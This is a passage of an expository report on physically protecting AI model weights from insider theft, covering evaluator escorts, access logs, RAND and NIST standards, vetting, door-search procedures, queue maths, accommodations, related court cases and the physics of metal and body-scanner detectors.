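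At SL5, an outside evaluator testing a model on the protected network would have to work inside a Red Zone. The network has no connection to the outside, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as critical assets because a rival could use them to imitate the model. An evaluator who comes for a week is unlikely to have completed the company's highest vetting, so a SenL-5 holder would have to stay with them throughout.

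These security measures conflict with the evaluator's independence. The escort works for the company under evaluation and can see which tests the evaluator runs. The evaluator also cannot load their own test questions directly, because all outside data must first pass through an isolated staging area where the company screens it for malicious content. The draft explicitly applies this rule to evaluation data and prompts, and staff review whatever the automated screening flags. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret until the test begins would need a different arrangement.

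The company could vet a few people from the evaluator's organisation to SenL-5 well before they are needed. They could then work without an escort, but they would still have to work in pairs and accept the company's monitoring and its restrictions on what they do after the job ends. For short visits, the escort could watch the evaluator's movements without seeing the screen, and the two organisations could agree in advance on who screens the test data and which results may leave. Under either arrangement, evaluators should go through the same search at the door as employees.

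### Logs and the end of access

Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, and they may deter people who know they exist. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for cameras and access logs at computing facilities, with records kept for 90 days. That would have covered the OpenAI recorder case, since the recordings prosecutors described date from the month staff found the device. It would have covered only a tiny part of the two decades during which Harold Martin removed documents.

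Door records take up so little space that storage is no reason to delete them. A thousand entries a day at 100 bytes each come to less than 40 MB a year. Video takes up much more space, and privacy law may limit how long a company can keep door records or video.

A log can help prevent harm only if someone reads it in time to act. Investigators studied Ivins's evenings in the laboratory only after the letters had killed people. Comparing records from different systems can reveal more than reading each one alone. If the Google engineer's badge was opening doors in California while he signed in from China, matching the door log against the network log would have exposed the contradiction within a day.

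Withdrawing access keeps former employees out if the AI company cancels their badges, logins and right to escort others at the same moment and tells the guards. Contractors are easier to miss because their employer may move them to another job without telling the AI company. Withdrawing access also does nothing about what a person has already taken. The Google engineer had downloaded his collection of files before he resigned, so cancelling his access that day would have been too late.

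Thiergart and colleagues want the insider threat programme to be able to suspend someone's access when risk indicators emerge. Because real thieves are rare, most people suspended on these grounds will be innocent. If a company treats suspension as an accusation, managers will be reluctant to use it. A short, paid suspension with a quick review would be easier to accept.

### What the published standards require

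At SL3, RAND's 2024 benchmarks require every path from a public space to the servers to pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. SL4 bans devices near the weights and adds more guards, electronic surveillance and a meticulous log of all access. SL5 increases guarding again and applies the supervision rule to everyone, whatever their clearance. RAND also wants data-transfer policies strict enough to stop people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

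In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* expanded the SL3 outline into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, including some that insiders could use. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months, which is enough time for a company to hire guards, fit locks and start vetting people, but hardly enough to construct a building.

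In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues selected controls that companies have to plan years ahead if they want the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. Only three of these controls concern physical protection. They restrict unescorted entry, require vestibules and limit the signals that leak from equipment, but none requires guards to search anyone.

The draft's scope may explain the omission, since a company can hire and train searchers in months. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. SP 800-53 contains an optional control for perimeter checks to catch people removing information or equipment. But a search needs floor space beside the vestibule, lockers outside it and a private place for a secondary search. These are hard to add to a finished building, so the draft should include the space for a search even if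 the procedure can wait.

The draft's rules for rooms draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that keeps speech from carrying outside. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, alarms cover the entrances and the interior, and shielding contains radio signals. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys may adopt fewer of these rules than one that also wants to protect research ideas.

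An unofficial copy of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, marked as updated on 4 June 2026, contains 43 controls. Its section on *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* repeats the March provisions on construction, sound, alarms and emissions, and still doesn't include searching people. A company could build everything in that section and people could still carry phones into the room, unless the company also enforced the ban on wireless devices.

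NIST is working on standards for AI data centres, but its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and personnel to a related initiative. Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk and count AI agents among them because agents act autonomously. They add that tenants, model owners and data centre operators who share infrastructure must trust one another. At a rented site, a laboratory may depend on guards and technicians whom another company chose and vetted.

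The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts. The companion work on buildings and personnel could therefore matter a great deal to companies that sell to the US government.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares widely used standards and identifies physical security as one of several gaps. It found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against leaking signals outside classified environments. Operators can treat an AI site like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, but neither approach gives outsiders a consistent basis for judging the result.

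### Can a company clear its own people?

A government can check an applicant against intelligence and law-enforcement records that private companies may not see. In the United States, lying on the government form is also a crime, while someone who lies on a company's form mostly risks losing the job. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but admit that private vetting is inherently limited. They ask whether SL5 will need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The June copy still lists this under *Open Questions*.

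Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Martin all held government clearances, so a clearance does not rule out theft. But their cases do not show that clearances are useless, because nobody can count the thefts that rejected applicants would have committed. None of the four was a foreign agent whom a search of secret files would obviously have exposed. Government records are likely to help most against an applicant whom a foreign intelligence service has already recruited, the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop.

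Private vetting is therefore a reasonable substitute at SL3, where the main worries are criminals and disgruntled employees. At SL5 it leaves a gap that longer interviews will not close. Government clearance would be difficult to use because the United States normally grants it only to citizens, and AI companies recruit researchers from many countries. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Companies can partly compensate by giving such staff restricted interfaces and keeping the custodian group small.

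Self-certification has a weaker justification. Under ICD 705, a government official accredits the room, whereas the SL5 draft leaves this to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. That person knows the building well but answers to executives who lose money every week it stays closed. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team with the power to refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders. That would help, but an outsider would still have to rely on the company's word.

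RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI. Without waiting for a regulator, an AI company could hire an independent assessor with experience accrediting intelligence facilities. The company could let the assessor inspect the vestibules, read the access logs and refuse to sign off. The assessor would have no access to government records on applicants, but could judge locks, staffing and escorts as well as an official could. Companies could replace self-certification sooner than the other substitute in the draft.

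## Running the search at the door

An assessor can inspect a vestibule when it is quiet, but has to watch searches during a shift change to judge them, because the results depend on what guards do while people are queuing.

PE-3(2), NIST's optional control for checking information and equipment leaving a site, gives those guards little guidance. According to myctrl.tools' *PE-3(2) Facility And Systems*, a third-party copy of the NIST text, each organisation decides the extent, frequency and randomness of the checks. A company could therefore formally comply by opening a few bags a month.

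Many cloud providers don't have to go even that far. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US government agencies, lists 51 physical controls in *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* but includes PE-3(2) in none of its baselines. Every baseline includes PE-16, which requires providers to authorise and record components entering and leaving. An auditor working from a baseline will therefore check the paperwork for a server but may never ask what people carry. The details of a working search procedure have to come from elsewhere, mainly nuclear sites and secure intelligence rooms.

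### From the notice to the exit

The company should explain the search long before anyone reaches the door. The employment contract and the visitor's invitation can set out which items are prohibited, how guards search, and what happens if someone refuses. A notice at the door should state that anyone who refuses a search will not go any further. A rule of the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand requires airport security staff to tell people this at each screening point.

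The US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by private employers, but California's constitution also protects privacy against private companies. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the state's Supreme Court held that courts should weigh the intrusion against the reasons for it. Advance notice and consent count in the company's favour. An employee who first hears about the search at the door, with a queue behind them, has no real chance to object, so the company should get consent at hiring and again whenever it changes the procedure.

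People leave phones, watches, earbuds and other portable electronic devices in lockers. The lockers should be outside the vestibule, far enough from any meeting room that a stored phone picks up nothing useful. People need a landline number for family emergencies, or they will look for reasons to keep their phones.

Guards should treat a watch that somebody declares before screening as a mistake and follow up only if it keeps happening. If declaring it leads to a disciplinary file, the next person who brings a watch by mistake will keep quiet.

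People and their belongings are then screened separately. In its guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear sites in the United States, prefers equipment to pat-downs for entry searches because equipment is less intrusive. The New Zealand rule requires staff to try each detector on a standard test piece before a period of searching, and to use it only if it responds. At US nuclear power plants, guards must switch to a visual and physical search whenever the equipment is out of service or not working satisfactorily. An AI facility needs a similar rule, because the easy choice when a scanner is broken and the queue is long is to let people through.

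After an alarm, the guard asks the person to remove the likely cause and screens them again, even if they have a plausible explanation. If the alarm persists, two officers search the person in a private room, and the person chooses the sex of the officer who touches them. That officer explains each step first, starts with a handheld instrument, and pats down only the area where the alarm was triggered. A private employer has little justification for asking anyone to undress. If the alarm is still unexplained, a supervisor can refuse entry for the day, with pay, while someone investigates.

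Refusal is much harder to handle at exit than at entry, where guards can turn the person away. Private guards who hold an employee against their will risk a claim of false imprisonment. Many legal systems let a company briefly detain someone it has good reason to suspect of theft, but a refusal alone is weak evidence. The guard can ask for the company's property, explain that refusing breaches the contract, suspend the person's access and call a manager. Guards should not keep the outer vestibule door locked to hold someone who refuses, and they need a script written with a lawyer before the first refusal.

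Each search should leave a short record of the time, the lane, the reason for any secondary search and the outcome. These records let a supervisor notice if a guard has sent nobody to secondary search for a month. They should not contain anyone's medical explanation for an alarm.

The exit search needs its own list, covering storage media, company hardware and documents, and guards compare what they find with the written releases.

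The most demanding public model comes from section 73.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to certain US sites that hold large enough amounts of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Everyone who leaves the area containing the material goes through at least two separate searches. The second search may be random if the area holds the material only as an alloy or in sealed form. A team of at least two people who have no access to the area searches vehicles, tools, packages and rubbish.

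That last requirement would suit an AI facility almost unchanged. Two guards without access to the Red Zone would check the failed drives, packaging and waste that leave it, so nobody who works with the weights could approve what is taken out. Another nuclear rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets people walk directly from one material access area into an adjoining one without an exit search. A company with several connected Red Zones could do the same and post its guards where people leave the protected space altogether.

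### Whom to search, and for what

US nuclear rules differ on whether guards should search cleared staff every time. Section 73.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an entry search of everyone except employees with a federal access authorisation, whom guards search at random intervals. The rule is looser for these employees because the material it covers gives off harmful radiation a metre away, which makes it dangerous to steal. Model weights have no such protection, and the people with the highest clearance are the ones who can access them.

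The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* is stricter, subjecting everyone to the entry search except law enforcement officers on official duty. An AI company could reasonably search a random share of people at its outer door, where the assets are still behind several more locks, and everyone at the boundary of a Red Zone. It could also screen everyone there with a detector and send a random share on to secondary search, whether or not the alarm sounds.

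If a company can search in only one direction, the choice depends on what is in the room. An executive meeting room needs an entry search to keep recorders out, while the case for an exit search is stronger at a server hall. An entry search still gives the server hall some protection against theft, because a thief who could not bring in a drive has to find one inside, where the company keeps an inventory of them.

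Guards and executives are the groups most likely to ask for an exemption. The reactor rule has a narrow one that lets armed officers on duty return to the protected area without a search for firearms. This makes sense because they are already carrying guns, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to their phones or memory cards. Guards need radios, so the company should issue these on site and keep them there between shifts. Officers from another team should search the guards, since colleagues on the same shift have to work together afterwards.

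Executives often have access to the most sensitive meetings and carry more devices than anyone else. They also decide the guards' budget, so guards will hesitate to stop them. The rule needs to say that it applies to executives, and it helps if other people see the chief executive queue at the lockers. A guard who has had to let one vice-president skip the search will find it awkward to stop the next person who claims to be in a hurry.

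A technician's own toolbox may hold a hundred items, and a guard has to judge each of them twice. If the facility issues tools from a store inside the controlled area, the technician brings almost nothing for the guard to inspect. However, staff at the store have to count every tool back in, and some repairs need a manufacturer's own test equipment.

The company can buy such equipment and keep it on site, or inspect it in advance and seal it between visits. Diagnostic laptops deserve the most attention because they have storage and a network connection, and their users have a good reason to plug them into a server. A laptop that the company owns, prepares and erases after each job is safer than one that travels between customers.

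Spare parts brought into the facility need a separate check. The nuclear rule on material access areas requires guards to search incoming packages for counterfeit substitutes that could help someone steal the real material. The AI equivalent is a dummy drive or accelerator. Recording serial numbers on entry and comparing them with those in the rack after the repair makes a substitution much harder to hide.

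### What other regimes look for

A company that borrows a search procedure also borrows its target list, and most of the detailed procedures began with guns or uranium.

| Regime | Main targets | On entry | On exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors (section 73.55) | Weapons, explosives, items for sabotage | Everyone, with narrow exemptions | No routine search in the search programme |
| US sites with weapons-usable material (section 73.46) | Weapons on entry, nuclear material on exit | Everyone, with narrow exemptions | Everyone, at least twice; the second sometimes random |
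| US secure intelligence rooms | Prohibited devices, classified material | Everyone or a random share | Everyone or a random share |
| SP 800-53, PE-3(2) | Information and system components | None required | At a frequency the organisation sets |
| Microsoft's data centre floors | Unapproved devices and data | Everyone | Everyone |

The reactor rule exists to prevent sabotage, so its searches are not meant to catch someone leaving with a laptop full of stolen files. Section 73.46 deals with theft, but its guards are looking for uranium and plutonium, which emit radiation that takes heavy shielding to hide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends combining radiation and metal detection at the exit so that guards can find the material whether or not it is shielded. A memory card emits no radiation, so an AI company can copy the double search and the independent team but cannot expect the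 same detection probability.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that promotes safe and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, recommends the same two-way pattern, with people, vehicles and packages subject to search for prohibited items on the way in and for nuclear material on the way out of the inner area. Its guidance on insiders describes them by their access, authority and knowledge, all of which matter at a checkpoint. An insider knows when the queue is longest and may have the authority to hurry a guard, which is another reason for an outside team to do the searching.

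US intelligence agencies face a problem closer to that of AI facilities because they worry about documents and recording devices. The directive that governed their secure rooms before ICD 705 let each security authority decide whether to inspect everyone or a random share, and whether to include staff or only visitors. It also advised a legal review. The stated purpose of the inspections was to deter people from removing classified material or bringing in prohibited items, which is a more modest aim than catching them. Random inspections may well deter employees who fear for their careers, though not a foreign state's agent who needs only one trip.

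The big cloud operators publish brief descriptions of their searches. Microsoft's is the most specific. Staff and visitors go through full-body metal detection when they enter and leave the data centre floor, and they may take in only approved devices. They go through another security scan before leaving the building. Google lists metal detectors among its safeguards and emphasises that fewer than 1% of its employees ever enter a data centre. Amazon puts more emphasis on staffed entrances, repeated multi-factor authentication and control of storage media, which stay in its custody until staff have securely decommissioned them.

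These are the companies' own descriptions, and they include no detection rates. Still, they make it hard to argue that searching people on the way in and out is impractical at a commercial data centre. It is harder at a research office, where people come and go all day. Thorough searches are practical for Google because it has few visitors, but a laboratory whose researchers work inside a Red Zone would have to search hundreds of people every day.

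The reactor rule may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace detailed physical security rules with criteria based on performance and risk. The agency expects its whole package of changes, including new drug-testing rules, to save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

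The summary of the proposal does not address searches specifically. A performance rule would suit AI companies in principle, because their buildings and staff vary, but it works only if somebody measures performance. Until a company can show what its searches find, a fixed requirement such as "everyone, every time" is easier to check.

### Getting 300 people through

Suppose 300 people arrive at a shift change and the company allows 30 minutes to search them all. At 15 seconds each, a single lane would take 75 minutes, so the site needs three lanes.

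If guards send 10% of people to a three-minute secondary search, those 30 searches take 90 staff-minutes and occupy three more officers for the whole half hour. If each search needs two officers, that doubles to 180 staff-minutes and six officers. Halving the false alarm rate would save as much work here as halving the length of each secondary search, and a short guide to what to wear may prevent some false alarms at no cost.

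The secondary search has to take place away from the lane. If the lane stopped for each one, the average time per person would rise from 15 seconds to 33 (15 plus a tenth of 180), and the site would need six lanes instead of three. If a planner leaves out the private room, the site will therefore need more lanes, or guards will skip the secondary search when the queue is long.

Three lanes also leave little spare capacity. If one breaks down, admitting all 300 people takes 37.5 minutes. If everyone arrives at once and all three lanes are working, admission takes 25 minutes. Each person then spends an average of about 12.6 minutes waiting and being screened, which adds up to about 63 hours of working time. If an equally large group leaves at the same time, the exit search would need another three lanes.

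The vestibules may be slower than the search. If each person takes 20 seconds to pass through a vestibule, as assumed earlier, 300 people would need four vestibules to get through in half an hour. With only three vestibules, adding a fourth search lane would just move the queue from the search to the vestibules.

Staggering the shifts is usually cheaper than either. If 150 people arrive in each of two half-hour periods, two lanes are enough. *Data Center Security Principles*, a reference guide from the Security Industry Association, the American trade body for security companies, recommends choosing the measure that affects operations least when two offer equal protection at equal cost. Staggered shifts fit that advice better than a shorter search, which would save time but reduce protection.

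### Hearing aids, pumps and turbans

A hearing aid contains a microphone, and many current models connect to phones by radio. An insulin pump may also have a radio, and going without the pump can seriously harm its user. Both are portable electronic devices, and a guard at a busy door should not be the one to decide whether to allow them in.

The company should decide in advance which medical devices employees may bring in. An employee tells a small medical and security team which device they use, and the team looks for a version that meets the need with less risk. It might approve a hearing aid without a radio, or pay for a second one that stays on site. The guard sees only an approval with the device's description and serial number, and checks that they match the device. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what an employer may ask about an employee's health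 and requires it to keep the answers in separate, confidential files.

Guards should never ask anyone to disconnect an insulin pump. Some manufacturers advise against exposing their pumps or glucose sensors to X-rays or body scanners, so users need an alternative such as a visual check and a pat-down. People with implanted heart devices also need an alternative. An unfamiliar visitor with a medical device is harder to accommodate at short notice, and the host may have to move the meeting to a room outside the searched area.

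None of this proves that the device is harmless. A doctor's letter can confirm that a person needs a hearing aid, but not what electronics are inside it. For a few rooms, the company may have to either accept that risk or arrange the work differently. It should compare the risk with others it already accepts. One approved device whose user works beside a colleague is probably less dangerous than a hundred badly searched bags.

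People in religious dress need privacy during a search more than they need an exemption from screening. Guards can screen somebody in a turban or headscarf with the same instrument as everyone else and search further only after an alarm or a random selection. They conduct the further search in a private room, with an officer of the sex the person chooses, and if the garment must come off, they let the person remove and replace it. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may refuse a religious accommodation only if it would substantially increase the costs of the business. Providing a private room and a few extra minutes would rarely increase costs that much.

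The target list also affects how guards treat religious objects. Some Sikhs carry a kirpan, a small ceremonial blade, which an airport procedure treats as a weapon. A guard looking for data carriers has no reason to refuse it, though the company may have a separate weapons policy. Copying an airport's list would create a conflict over the kirpan without making the weights any safer.

Pregnant employees may prefer to avoid a scanner even where health authorities consider it safe. If the company offers everybody a pat-down instead, nobody has to disclose a pregnancy to ask for one. The same choice helps people with implants or past trauma, who don't have to give guards a reason either.

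### When everyone leaves at once

A fire alarm suspends the exit search because people must be able to get out immediately, without waiting for a guard or a scanner. The Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor operators to fit emergency exits with alarms and with locks that still let people out promptly. It also requires them to give emergency workers prompt access.

After a fire evacuation, an AI facility can recover some control if the assembly point is inside the site fence. Guards can count people there and search them before anyone goes to a car or back into the building. The space has to be far enough from the fire and large enough for the whole shift. Guards should not delay medical treatment for a search, and in bad weather they may not be able to keep people there for long.

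Firefighters and paramedics enter without being searched. Under US intelligence rules, emergency crews can also enter secure rooms regardless of clearance, with an escort where practical. Afterwards the security team checks the rooms for anything left behind and compares the hardware with the inventory. It should do the same after a false alarm or a drill, because people leave without an exit search then too. The company has some choice over when to hold a drill, so it can lock the racks and put extra guards at the assembly point first.

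### Pay and fingerprints

Some jurisdictions require companies to pay employees for time spent in the search, and others do not. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), Nevada warehouse workers who packed orders for Amazon customers claimed pay for about 25 minutes a day of exit screening. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that federal law did not require pay because the screening was not an "integral and indispensable" part of the work the employer had hired them to do.

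States may be more generous. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), the California Supreme Court decided that Apple had to pay its shop workers for waiting for and undergoing exit searches of their bags and personal Apple devices. The workers estimated that this usually took five to 20 minutes and sometimes as long as 45. Apple argued that they could avoid the search by leaving their bags at home, but the court considered how much control Apple had over them while they waited. Apple later settled for about $30 million. In 2021, Pennsylvania's highest court also ruled for Amazon warehouse workers.

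Several frontier laboratories have their main offices in California. *Frlekin* concerned exits, but an employee waiting in a compulsory entry queue on company premises has a similar argument for pay. The simplest course is to put the time clock before the entry search and after the exit search. This matters most for guards, cleaners and technicians on hourly pay. Many researchers receive a fixed salary, so the company loses working time when they wait but owes no overtime.

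Paying employees for the time they wait to be searched also gives the company a reason to shorten the wait, for example by adding a lane or staggering shifts. Otherwise, it can let the queue grow on employees' unpaid time.

Biometric checks create different legal obligations. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints and scans of face or hand geometry, so it affects the identity check in the vestibule more than the search for objects. A company must obtain written consent, publish a retention policy, and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company can keep door logs longer than fingerprint templates if it stores the two separately.

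People can sue under the Act without showing that anyone misused their data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times by registering truck drivers' fingerprints at its gates without proper consent, and the court entered a judgment of $228 million. The judge later set the damages aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

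Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that a person scanned repeatedly by the same method can recover damages only once. For 300 employees, damages would total $300,000 for negligence or $1.5 million for recklessness. If each scan had counted separately, two scans a day for 250 working days would have brought the negligence total to $150 million. A company that doesn't want to rely on its consent forms can use a badge, a PIN and a guard who compares faces with photographs, but entry will be slower.

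## What each detector senses and what it misses

The number of lanes and officers determines how many people a checkpoint can handle, but what it can find depends on which physical properties its detectors respond to, such as how well an object conducts electricity or absorbs X-rays. No detector at a door responds to data. A drive full of model weights gives the same signal as a blank one, so guards can only look for the storage device itself.

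### What "non-metallic" means

People who sell and buy detectors use "non-metallic" to mean three different things. One is a carrier with no metal at all, such as a sheet of paper with an encryption key written on it, which a metal detector will not respond to at any setting.

A recorder in a plastic housing may have no visible metal, but it contains copper tracks, solder and contacts, and usually a battery. A sensitive enough metal detector will respond to these parts.

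Finally, it can mean harmless material that covers an object, such as a coat or the lining of a bag. A metal detector's magnetic field passes through cloth and plastic almost unchanged, so a phone in a coat pocket is hidden from a guard's sight but gives much the same signal as a phone in the hand.

Data carriers nearly always belong with the electronics. A memory card stores data in silicon, which is not a metal, but it needs metal conductors to move the data in and out. A microSD card is therefore usually a low-metal object, meaning one with no metal, or too little to set off a metal detector at its working setting. Because the definition depends on the setting, the same card might count as low-metal for a detector that a stadium uses to find guns, but not for a very sensitive one. When a vendor says that a product finds "non-metallic threats", the buyer should ask which of the three the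 vendor means and which objects the vendor tested it on.

### Metal detectors

A walk-through metal detector is a doorway with coils in its sides. A changing current in the transmitting coils creates a changing magnetic field across the opening, which drives small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in any metal that passes through. These currents produce their own weak magnetic field, which changes the voltage in the receiving coils. If the change is large enough, the alarm sounds. As *Efficient Computation of Magnetic Polarizability Tensor Spectral Signatures for Object Characterisation* (2023) explains, a hand-held detector works the same way, with both sets of coils in the part that the guard moves over the body.

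The signal depends heavily on the object's size. Ledger, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Metallic Objects using Spectral MPT Signatures*, give a formula for a small metal object surrounded by material that does not conduct. The change in the magnetic field is the product of the detector's field at the object, a factor for the distance to the receiving coil, and the object's response, which contains the factor *a*³, where *a* is the object's size. Halving every dimension of a good conductor therefore leaves about an eighth of the signal, and reducing each to a tenth leaves about a thousandth.

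For very small pieces of metal, the signal can fall faster than the cube of their size. The response also depends on a quantity ν = *a*²ωμ₀σ, where ω is the angular frequency of the field (2π times its frequency), μ₀ is a physical constant and σ is the metal's conductivity. The cube law holds when ν is much larger than 1. When ν is much smaller than 1, the eddy currents are weak and the response of a non-magnetic metal scales roughly with *a*³ times ν, or the fifth power of size, so halving the size leaves only about one thirty-second of the signal. For copper at an illustrative frequency of 10 kilohertz, ν is about 470 when *a* is one centimetre and about 1 when it is half a millimetre.

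A typical phone has about 500 times the volume of a microSD card, and a larger share of the phone is metal. A metal detector can therefore find phones at a setting that most clothing doesn't trigger. If guards raise the sensitivity far enough to find a card, zips, rivets and underwired bras will also trigger it.

Distance weakens the signal as well. The object's own field falls with the cube of the distance to the receiving coil. Far from a small transmitting coil, the field that reaches the object falls in the same way, so doubling the distance can cut the signal to one sixty-fourth. A hand-held detector makes up for its small coils by passing close to the body.

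The cube law cannot predict whether a particular object will set off a particular walk-through detector. *Generalised Magnetic Polarizability Tensors* (2017) notes that people pass so close to the detector's coils that the field can vary considerably across a single object. A facility therefore has to test its own detector with the object in question.

The best-known American test was designed for weapons. Paulter (2003), in *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection*, set out three classes of detector for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. Detectors in the large class must find handguns, those in the medium class must find knives with blades longer than 7.5 centimetres, and those in the small class must find small weapons and items that can defeat security devices. A mechanical arm moves each test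 object through the doorway at nine positions based on an average man's body. The tester then repeats the pass 50 times with the object and position that gave the weakest response, and the detector must sound an alarm every time.

Paulter calls this a detection probability of 100%, but 50 successes in 50 trials can't prove that. A detector that finds the object 94% of the time would still find it in all 50 trials about one time in 20. The trials also leave out variation between people, because the arm makes the same movement each time.

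The test for false alarms is looser. The detector must raise no alarm in at least 20 of 25 passes with harmless items, so a detector with a true false alarm rate of 30% would pass the test about one time in five. Paulter applies this test only to the large and medium classes. A detector in the small class, the one closest to what an AI facility needs, could alarm on almost everyone's belongings and still meet the standard.

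GlobalSpec's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) lists a newer standard, ASTM F3566, which covers all walk-through detectors used to find metal contraband on people. The National Institute of Justice's *Hand-Held Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (2003) sets separate requirements for hand-held models. It is reasonable for a security team to require certification to any of these standards as a minimum when buying, but the team should also run its own trials with a phone, a portable drive, a small recorder and a memory card.

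For tests on people, Paulter's standard also specifies a "clean tester", who has no metal items such as a belt buckle, buttons, jewellery, keys, coins, metal-framed glasses or shoes with metal supports. An airport cannot ask this of its passengers, but an AI company can ask it of 300 employees who use the same door every day. It could issue metal-free shoes and overalls to technicians and keep tools and badges that contain metal inside the controlled area. The detector could then run at a more sensitive setting without causing more false alarms. Researchers are less likely to accept a uniform, though many would accept plastic glasses frames if the company paid for them.

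The building can also cause false alarms. Paulter requires that metal walls, steel-reinforced floors and a moving metal door not set off the detector. A search lane beside an access control vestibule may have all of these, so the installer should test the detector in place with the doors opening and closing.

A detector that measures over a range of frequencies could help guards tell a set of keys from a drive. Many objects of different shapes produce the same response at a single frequency. Ledger and colleagues compute how the response changes with frequency, which gives a software classifier more information about an object's shape and metal. They aim to separate guns and knives from harmless objects, and their results come from calculations rather than a checkpoint trial. They report that measured responses typically have errors of 1% to 5%, which would make similar objects harder to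 separate. Employees carry a fairly small range of everyday objects, so the approach may suit an AI facility better than an airport.

Few detectors are better for screening staff every day than walk-through metal detectors. People don't have to stop or raise their arms, and they receive no X-ray dose. CJTTEC's *Contraband Detection Technology in Correctional Facilities*, a guide for prison managers from an American testing centre, gives a price range of about $5,000 to $100,000 for walk-through detectors of various kinds. Many hand-held detectors cost $100 to $500 but take longer to use, so they suit secondary searches better than the main lane.

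### Ferromagnetic detectors

Ferromagnetic detectors sense materials that become strongly magnetised, such as iron, nickel, cobalt and many of their alloys. A detector, often a free-standing pole, transmits nothing and measures how these materials disturb the surrounding magnetic field as they move past. It does not respond to copper, aluminium or gold, so it avoids some of the false alarms that jewellery and foil would cause in an ordinary metal detector.

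Phones are easy to detect because their speakers and other parts contain magnets or steel. CJTTEC notes that the detector can find a phone that is switched off or has no battery. Hard disk drives also contain strong magnets. Solid-state drives and memory cards have no moving parts and need no magnet, so they will probably produce a much weaker response, or none.

The ferromagnetic detector did poorly in the best-documented independent trial, partly because the trial used it for the wrong job. The National Institute of Justice paid for the trial, which tested four hand-held devices of three kinds at a medium-security prison in Pennsylvania (Corrections Today, 2016). The target phones included smartphones and cheap "burner" phones, and the testers put each one in one of four containers, according to the Office of Justice Programs. In searches of cells, the ferromagnetic detector found 56% of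 the phones. It also gave false alarms on 38% of authorised electronics and 76% of non-electronic objects.

On those figures, the detector went off more often for harmless non-electronic objects than for phones. A prison cell is full of steel, and the device was meant for searching people, so the trial shows what happens when guards use it near metal furniture or server racks but not how well it would work in a doorway.

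CJTTEC's *Cellphone Contraband Detection Using Portable Ferromagnetic Detectors in a Correctional Environment* describes a more relevant trial at a Utah prison. Testers placed phones and small iron objects on people and inside other items, then repeatedly moved them past two detector models. Officers then used both in their daily work for 30 days. CJTTEC gives the results only to prison and law enforcement professionals, but an AI company could ask whether its security team qualifies, or run the same trial with the items it wants to detect.

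Ferromagnetic detectors suit daily use because people can walk past them without stopping. They add little independent protection against memory cards, because a small card with little metal will probably also get past an ordinary metal detector. They are more useful for finding phones and watches at doors where a walk-through detector will not fit.

### Millimetre-wave body scanners

The familiar airport body scanner sends out radio waves with wavelengths of a few millimetres to about a centimetre. They pass through most clothing and reflect from the skin. An object on the body changes the reflection because of its shape and material, so the scanner can reveal plastic, ceramic and thick paper as well as metal. Some models only measure the waves that the body gives off naturally.

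The scanner's waves don't penetrate far into the body, so they can't show anything inside it. Wavelength also limits how much detail the scanner can resolve. At 30 gigahertz, for example, the wavelength is one centimetre. A phone is many wavelengths long, but a microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimetres and is only a millimetre thick, so a scanner that shows phones clearly may do much worse with cards.

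In US airports, software interprets the reflections, so no officer has to look at an image of the passenger's body. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the software checks for metallic and non-metallic threats such as weapons and explosives, and an alarm may lead to a pat-down of the part of the body that triggered it. A company would have to find out whether the manufacturer can adjust the software for data carriers, because software that ignores small flat objects to avoid false alarms could miss them.

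False alarms have been a serious problem. An old, undated article in Interference Technology reported that France and Germany had decided against the scanners because folds in clothing, buttons and even sweat set off false alarms. In Germany the false positive rate was 54%, so about half the people scanned had a pat-down that found nothing. If 300 people went through during a half-hour shift change and each secondary search took one officer three minutes, that rate would mean 162 searches and require 17 officers. The 10% rate assumed earlier would require three.

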